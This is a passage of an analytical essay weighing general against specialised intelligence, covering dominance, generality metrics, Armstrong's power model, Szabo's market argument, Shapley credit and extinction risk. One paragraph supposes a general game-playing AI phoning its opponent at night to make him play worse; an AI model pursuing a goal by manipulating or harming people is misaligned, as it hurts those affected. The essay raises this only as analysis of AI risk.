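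This is a better conclusion than the writer Kevin Kelly's. In an essay discussed in The New Atlantis, Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He points out that no evidence supports placing a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in a single order. The New Atlantis commentary adds that dogs read human behaviour in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools and dogs don't. These are good examples of pairs with no clear order, but they don't show that every comparison is meaningless, since a healthy gorilla is surely more intelligent than a sea sponge.

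The linguist Galit Sassoon has suggested a different rule for "intelligent", under which whoever reaches a certain standard on more qualities is more intelligent. The result depends heavily on the standard. If it is 30, the generalist in the example passes four tasks and the specialist passes one. If it is 50, the specialist still passes one and the generalist passes none. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that, under this rule, it also makes no difference how far a score exceeds the standard. With a standard of 50, a system that scores 90 on every task would count as no more intelligent than one that scores 60 on every task.

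D'Ambrosio and Hedden also remark that a rule for applying "intelligent" might not need to cover wildly unrealistic cases, such as a person with superb verbal ability and terrible spatial reasoning. Because people's abilities tend to be correlated, we rarely have to decide how much weight to give each one. Stockfish is a real case, and its abilities are far more lopsided than that imaginary person's. In ordinary use, we have never had to apply "more intelligent" to such cases, which may be why people's intuitions about chess engines vary so much.

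### Pairs that need no weights

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The dominant system ranks higher under any sensible weighting of the tasks. A scientific calculator dominates a basic one if it does everything the basic one does just as well and also finds logarithms. Stockfish presumably dominates Deep Blue, since it plays better chess and is no worse at anything else.

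But dominance leaves most pairs without an order. If two systems were equally matched, and their results on $n$ tasks were independent and never tied, one of them would dominate the other with a probability of

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is about 0.2 per cent for ten tasks. Abilities that rise and fall together make dominance more common. Specialisation makes it rarer, because a specialist is hard to beat at its own task and easy to beat elsewhere. Neither Stockfish nor an ordinary adult dominates the other.

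Dominance also depends on the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that no system dominates any other across all computable environments. If two systems ever act differently, someone can construct an environment that rewards one from then on and gives the other nothing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a practical example. Nobody would want to be driven by Hutter's ideal universal learner, which starts out knowing nothing about roads, but Google's self-driving system would do worse than that learner in environments unrelated to driving.

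Tools can make dominance more common. A general program that can run Stockfish and use its moves is about as good as Stockfish at chess, and better at other things. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, although they recognise that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. On that approach, a generalist can dominate almost any specialist by including it as a tool. If we test systems without tools, Stockfish is still better at chess.

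When neither system dominates the other, a stated purpose can settle how much weight each ability gets. Someone choosing an assistant for a chess coach can reasonably put all the weight on chess, while someone choosing an office assistant can put almost none on it. Stating the purpose makes the ranking useful and lets other people check it, since they can see what it was for. But the ranking only shows which system is better for that purpose. To conclude that the system is more intelligent, one would also have to argue that intelligence means serving that purpose.

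### More than one number

Some researchers report several scores instead of one. Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately. A "competent" general system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one must do as well as the top tenth.

"Levels of AGI" compares systems only with people who already have the skill in question, so a system's chess is measured against that of chess players and its French against that of French speakers. This makes the standard surprisingly high. An ordinary adult who can't program, play chess or speak French would fall below the median on all three, and someone with enough gaps of this kind might not qualify as "competent" overall. We could call such a person generally intelligent only because people can learn these skills, and the ability to learn is what definitions like Chollet's are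 based on.

The two measures aren't fully independent, either. Generality here means the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so raising the target can make a system look narrower even if it hasn't changed. The generalist in the four-task example covers all four tasks with a target of 30 but none with a target of 50.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that Morris and colleagues have only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general", although it is a matter of degree. A program that plays three board games and one that plays a single game both count as narrow. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two columns with five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide how different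 two tasks must be to count as separate, such as whether chess and shogi are two tasks or one kind of problem.

It is also possible to measure generality without dividing tasks into subjects. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, arrange problems by difficulty instead. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

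$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Its spread describes how gradually its success falls away as problems get harder:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of 0 and is as general as possible, even if that difficulty is very low. A simple household assistant could therefore be highly general but not at all capable.

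Suppose a generalist solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. A specialist solves every chess problem up to difficulty 10 and no other problems, and half the problems at each level are chess problems. Both have a capability of 5, so capability alone doesn't distinguish them, but the generalist's spread is 0 and the specialist's is 5.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that the simpler method of judging generality by how even a system's task scores are can give the wrong answer. They describe two imaginary systems that each solve 15 out of 24 problems. One gets similar scores on six tasks but fails every problem in one subject, whose problems are spread across the tasks. The other reliably solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones. The first system looks more general when judged by its task scores, but the second does once difficulty is taken into account.

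The method has also been applied to real results. On 25 problems that involved continuing a series of letters, one program was more capable than a particular person but less general. In another set of tests, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. So people aren't always more general than programs, although these tests covered a tiny part of what people can do.

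The method shifts the problem of weighting from tasks to difficulties. If the specialist could solve its chess problems up to difficulty 20, its capability would be 10, twice the generalist's. But if we relabelled the scale so that each step beyond 5 counted a tenth as much, level 20 would become 6.5 and the specialist's capability would be 3.25, below the generalist's 5. Both scales put the problems in the same order, so anyone who wants to use the numbers has to justify the size of the steps between difficulties.

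Other proposals report even more numbers. Burnell and colleagues use ten separate scores, but they still have to combine several tests into one score for memory, for example, so the weighting problem remains on a smaller scale. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) suggests using the worst result within each family of tests. If the games family included a set of tests on Go, which Stockfish cannot play, Stockfish would score zero even for games.

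*A Definition of AGI* (2025) also measures ten kinds of ability but adds an overall score, which was 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5, both now old models. The paper describes their profiles as "jagged", with a serious weakness in storing long-term memories. An overall score hides such gaps. If the ten abilities count equally, a system could reach 57 per cent by scoring 57 on all of them, or by scoring 100 on five and 14 on the other five. The first system might be a passable assistant at most things, but the second would be nearly useless at half of them.

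### Comparing speed with range

If capability and generality are separate quantities, asking whether one exceeds the other may be a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. For example, it makes no sense to ask whether a sports car's top speed of 300 kilometres an hour is greater than a family car's range of 900 kilometres.

In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measures, capability has the same units as difficulty, while generality has the units of one divided by difficulty. It is therefore meaningless to say that one system's capability is greater than another's generality, just as it is meaningless to say that 300 kilometres an hour is less than 900 kilometres.

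If "general intelligence" just means generality, there is a good objection to the claim that a specialised capability exceeds it, because skill at one task and range of abilities are different things. Stockfish can play chess better than a person and still have a narrower range of abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Deep Blue and AlphaFold as superhuman at particular tasks, and separately describes a trend towards more general systems.

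General intelligence usually involves some level of performance as well as range, so a system that attempted every task and failed at all of them wouldn't have it. The claim that specialised computation exceeds general intelligence can also be about whole systems, as when someone asks whether Stockfish is more intelligent than a person. That question isn't a category mistake, because people can sensibly ask which of two cars is better overall. The answer depends on how much speed and range matter, but a car that reaches 300 kilometres an hour and can only travel 50 metres would lose under almost any weighting of the two.

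## Which counts for more by power, usefulness or survival?

Some writers judge specialised and general abilities by their results, asking which gives more power, which is more useful, or which helps a species last longer. Similarly, whether speed or range matters more in a car depends on where the driver wants to go.

### Three abilities multiplied together

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, showed in 2014 how a specialist could come out ahead on power. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives each system a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability. The system's power is the three scores multiplied together:

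$$P = \text{social} \times \text{spatial} \times \text{scientific}$$

This rule seems to favour generalists, because a system with a zero anywhere has no power at all. Armstrong chose it in response to a commenter, whose argument implied that a more general rival would overpower any being that was very weak in one area. He then supposes that the first three systems in this table take the same effort to build:

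| System | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, badly combined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |

The specialist wins because the assumption about effort lets it give up 5 points in each of two abilities and gain 90 in the third, compared with the generalist. If every point took the same effort, a specialist with the generalist's total of 30 points might score 20, 5 and 5, and its power would be 500. With two scores of 5, a specialist needs more than 40 in its best ability to beat the generalist, and more than 80 to beat the partial specialist.

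Armstrong suggests two reasons why excellence in one area could take so few resources. Social ability might be fairly easy to build but also easy to disrupt, so that adding spatial ability damages it. A system might also improve itself faster in a narrow field. Nobody has measured any of this, and Armstrong says only that it doesn't seem impossible.

The last row of the table combines a system that scores 100, 5 and 5 with one that scores 5, 100 and 5. If the pair kept the best of both, it would score 100, 100 and 5, and its power would be 50,000, twenty times that of either specialist. Armstrong assumes that the two interfere with each other so badly that the pair scores only 21, 21 and 5, which makes it weaker than one specialist alone. Scores of 23 instead of 21 would make the pair stronger than either specialist, so the model favours dividing up the work if teams perform even slightly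 better than he assumes.

Armstrong's specialist also needs some general ability. If its two weaker scores fell from 5 to 3, its power would drop to 900, below the generalist's. Stockfish has no social ability, so its power in this model is zero. Armstrong concludes that the most effective and dangerous AI might have "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" and an overwhelming advantage in one area. A commenter compared such a system to a dictator who is brilliant at taking power but stupid about what to do with it.

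The same commenter pointed out that a person can supply the general ability a tool lacks, so even a tool with none becomes one of Armstrong's dangerous specialists once somebody competent uses it. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* distinguishes the risk of losing control of AI, which depends on general intelligence, from many other serious risks that don't. Its main example is biological weapons, where a malicious expert supplies the missing general ability.

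Without such a person, a narrow system has few ways to achieve its goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo, which plans only in terms of legal Go moves, so it couldn't have phoned Lee Sedol in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day. A general system with the same goal might learn that people need sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them and that some internet services can place calls. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that a narrow system depends on its one approach working, while a general one can search through many.

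### Replacing people at everything

Bostrom expects the deepest changes to come from machines that can replace people in every kind of work. The Creative Process' *Highlights* quotes him on systems that go beyond automating specific tasks and "replicate the full generality of human thinking". He told Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, that people may exaggerate AI's effects on jobs in the very short term, but that fully successful AI could do basically everything. People would then need a new source of income, and many would also need a new source of meaning.

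He cares about breadth mainly because research in every field would speed up together. He told Reese (2017), in *Voices in AI*, that people might need 40,000 years to find a cure for ageing or a way to colonise the galaxy. If machines were better than people at science and invention, all of this could arrive soon afterwards. He calls this a "telescoping of the future".

Amdahl's law helps explain why the last few tasks matter so much. If machines did 90 per cent of research instantly, and people still had to do the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster. At 99 per cent, it would go a hundred times faster. People's speed would stop limiting research only if machines could do all of the work. A collection of specialised systems therefore leaves people as the bottleneck in any task that none of the systems can do.

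But a tenfold speed-up would already be an enormous change, so some of the deepest issues Bostrom raises might arise before machines can do everything. Armstrong asks which kind of system gives the most power for a given effort, while Bostrom asks which kind would transform the world most if someone built it. A specialised system that takes little effort to build could be the more powerful one for years, and a general system could still matter more in the end.

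Power is a poor measure of intelligence. If we measured it by deaths caused, smallpox would rank above the people who eradicated it, although a virus has no intelligence. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. People had eradicated it by 1980, which took a vaccine, extensive case tracing in remote villages, and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

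### Specialists in the marketplace

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, argued in 2011 that specialised machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the marketplace, if one existed at all. His main evidence is that the modern economy depends on extreme specialisation, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern. Engineers have automated thinking piece by piece, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these operations had its own period of very rapid growth, while intelligence in general did not. Around 1900, people regarded mental arithmetic as one of the main signs of intelligence. Hardly anyone now minds that machines do quadrillions of sums for every one that a person does in their head.

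The economy supports Szabo's argument less than it seems to, because its specialists are mostly people. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided up pin-making and produced about 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty a day. But if nobody had wanted pins, any of the ten could have learnt another trade, whereas a pin-making machine could not. The workshop is therefore at least as much evidence for division of labour among general learners as for machines that do only one thing.

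The case for a specialised machine also depends on how often people need it. If it costs $F$ to develop and saves $s$ on each use compared with a general machine, it pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{F}{s}$$

uses. A program that costs £100,000 and saves £2 a time has to be useful 50,000 times. Arithmetic and typesetting pass this test easily. Helping one family divide up a grandmother's furniture doesn't, so a general adviser gets that job even if a specialised one would have been better at it.

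A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly argues that people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution had produced any animal specialised for those jobs. Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that people took a very long time to become as powerful as they are, with each generation building on the work of earlier ones. That's true, but general learners are good at building on earlier work.

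Sales of language models since 2011 count against Szabo's prediction that the broader machine would lose. Many companies pay for a model that can also write poems and explain tax law, even if they only want help with programming. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that revenue doesn't prove a system is general, since narrow AI can make a lot of money too. That's true, but commercial success is relevant to Szabo's prediction whether or not the models match human generality. Specialised software is still in use, and a bank would be unwise to replace the program that adds up its accounts with a chatbot.

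Part of the reason may be that, as Szabo himself wrote, programmers spend most of their time on user interfaces and on converting data, because information passes so badly between people and software. Every specialised program adds to that work, whereas a person can explain many jobs to one language model in ordinary sentences. A general machine can therefore save its user time even if it is worse at each job.

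### Building and using specialists

Generalists can also borrow from specialists and make new ones. The person in Yudkowsky's example who imagines a dam with a honeycomb structure has borrowed from bees and beavers, which can't borrow from each other. People also designed Stockfish and can consult it whenever they want a good chess move, but Stockfish can't design or consult anything. On this view, general intelligence is worth more because it gives access to specialised abilities, which don't give access to it in return.

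There are exceptions. Evolution has no general intelligence, yet it produced people. The algorithm that trains a language model only adjusts numbers to reduce an error, but the resulting model can do thousands of different things. A delivery company's scheduling software directs a fleet of drivers, so in a sense a narrow program is using general intelligences. However, people chose which error the training algorithm reduces and which deliveries the software schedules. Evolution had no such guidance, but it took billions of years and had no particular goal.

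A commenter on Armstrong's post raises a harder case, an intelligence that specialises in creating other specialised intelligences. It might be excellent at this but terrible at deciding which ones to create. If it counted as a specialist, it would be a counterexample to the asymmetry. But if it could produce a good specialist for any task, it would have general intelligence, like Drexler's collection of services, though its poor judgement would make it dangerous.

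The asymmetry leaves open who deserves the credit when a generalist uses a specialist. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a November 2020 game in which the chess engine Komodo started two pawns down and beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Anyone who had copied Komodo's moves onto a board would also have beaten Nakamura, but nobody would call that person the better chess player.

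The economist Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing credit in 1953. It looks at every order in which the partners could have joined, and averages what each one adds on arrival. With one user and one tool, the user's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(U) + v(UT) - v(T)\big]$$

where $v(U)$ is the result the user gets alone, $v(T)$ is the tool's result alone and $v(UT)$ is the result they get together. The tool gets the rest.

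Suppose, with invented scores, that an accountant doing a company's accounts would get 20 out of 100 without a calculator, the calculator alone would get 0, and the two together would get 100. The accountant then gets 60 points of the credit and the calculator gets 40. In a chess game, a beginner might score 5 alone, an engine 99, and the two together 100. The beginner then gets 3 points of the credit and the engine gets 97.

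The chess result changes if someone has to start the engine and type in the opponent's moves. The engine alone then scores 0, and the beginner's share rises from 3 points to 52.5. Both results are correct, but for different tasks. The engine deserves nearly all the credit for choosing the moves, while the pair deserves the credit for getting a game played and won. People who say that Stockfish beats everyone are considering only the choice of moves, whereas the claim that general intelligence includes everything its tools can do relies on the broader task.

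Several advocates of narrow AI rely on such pairs. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist and powerful tools would help them. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* argues that developers should switch from general AI to powerful narrow AI, because nobody will ever be able to prove that a self-improving general system shares human values.

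A commenter on *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* adds that good narrow AI could deliver almost everything specific that people imagine general AI delivering, such as longer lives or better ways to limit climate change. Somebody would still have to choose those specific goals and notice when a project needs a tool that doesn't exist yet. These writers make a reasonable case that narrow AI would be useful enough, and perhaps safer. But their plans rely on people for general intelligence, so they can't show that general intelligence is worth less than the tools.

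### Horseshoe crabs and people

Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* (about 300,000 years). *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses this contrast to question whether general intelligence is as valuable as people assume. Other organisms without anything like general intelligence are also far older than humans. Sharks go back more than 400 million years, and cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, go back at least 2.7 billion.

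Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured clever animals either. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species died out. Small animals, burrowers and animals with varied diets were more likely to survive, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the factors that helped. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left empty.

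A large brain may even put a species at risk. Klotz cites a 2016 finding that mammals with larger brains were more likely to be in danger of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. In earlier research on birds, species with relatively large brains had lower death rates. Klotz infers that a trait can help individuals and still harm the species.

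Klotz's most troubling argument is that every major ability general intelligence provides can also cause a catastrophe. People took around 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. They can now also engineer diseases and disrupt the climate. Klotz suspects that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it, but his overall conclusion is that its long-term value is an open question.

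The comparison with horseshoe crabs is lopsided, though, because it sets a group of many species, most of which died out long ago, against a single species, *Homo sapiens*. Mammals as a group are more than 200 million years old. And since all known life has a common ancestor, the line that led to people has survived as long as the line that led to horseshoe crabs.

Klotz acknowledges that long-lived groups are also a selected sample. Trilobites, for example, had no general intelligence and died out after some 270 million years. He argues that some unintelligent groups have still lasted extraordinarily long, while no generally intelligent one has. But general intelligence is too new for any group that has it to have lasted that long.

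A rough calculation shows how little 300,000 years can reveal. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If the risk of extinction is constant, the chance that one survives its first 300,000 years is

$$e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$$

If general intelligence doubled the risk, the chance of surviving this long would be $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55, so people would probably have survived either way. The record therefore supports Klotz's cautious conclusion but gives almost no support to his stronger suggestion that general intelligence may do a species more harm than good. Any case for that suggestion has to rest on the new dangers, which have existed for less than a century.

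General intelligence may not be the only source of such dangers. When cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago, they probably poisoned many of the microbes around them. Some geologists think the cyanobacteria also set off an ice age in which ice covered most of the planet.

General intelligence can also remove dangers, which Klotz considers the most compelling objection to his argument. He answers that no species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. People have made a modest start, which no other animal could have attempted. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was some sixty times as wide as Dimorphos.

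The danger may come as much from a failure to cooperate as from intelligence. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a bus full of quarrelling schoolchildren speeding down a mountain road with nobody driving. A species with the same abilities but better institutions might have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. Klotz rejects the similar hope that AI engineers could keep the benefits of general intelligence without its risks, because nobody has explained how to separate them.

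Even if general intelligence shortens a species' life, horseshoe crabs aren't more intelligent than people. Some zircon crystals have lasted more than four billion years without any intelligence. Klotz doesn't claim that longer survival means greater intelligence. He separates survival value from other kinds of value and grants that understanding, creativity and moral reasoning may matter however long a species lasts.

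He also doesn't rank specialised intelligence above general intelligence. He sets specialised abilities such as bats' echolocation aside at the start because they raise different questions, and some of his examples suggest that specialisation is risky. Sabre-toothed cats had teeth suited to killing large prey and died out when large prey became scarce. The animals that survived mass extinctions best often had broad diets and could live in many habitats. Such breadth isn't general intelligence, but it is closer to that than to being good at one thing.

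Artificial specialists depend on people to survive. Copies of Stockfish are on so many computers that no single accident could destroy them all. But every copy needs people to supply electricity and maintain the hardware.
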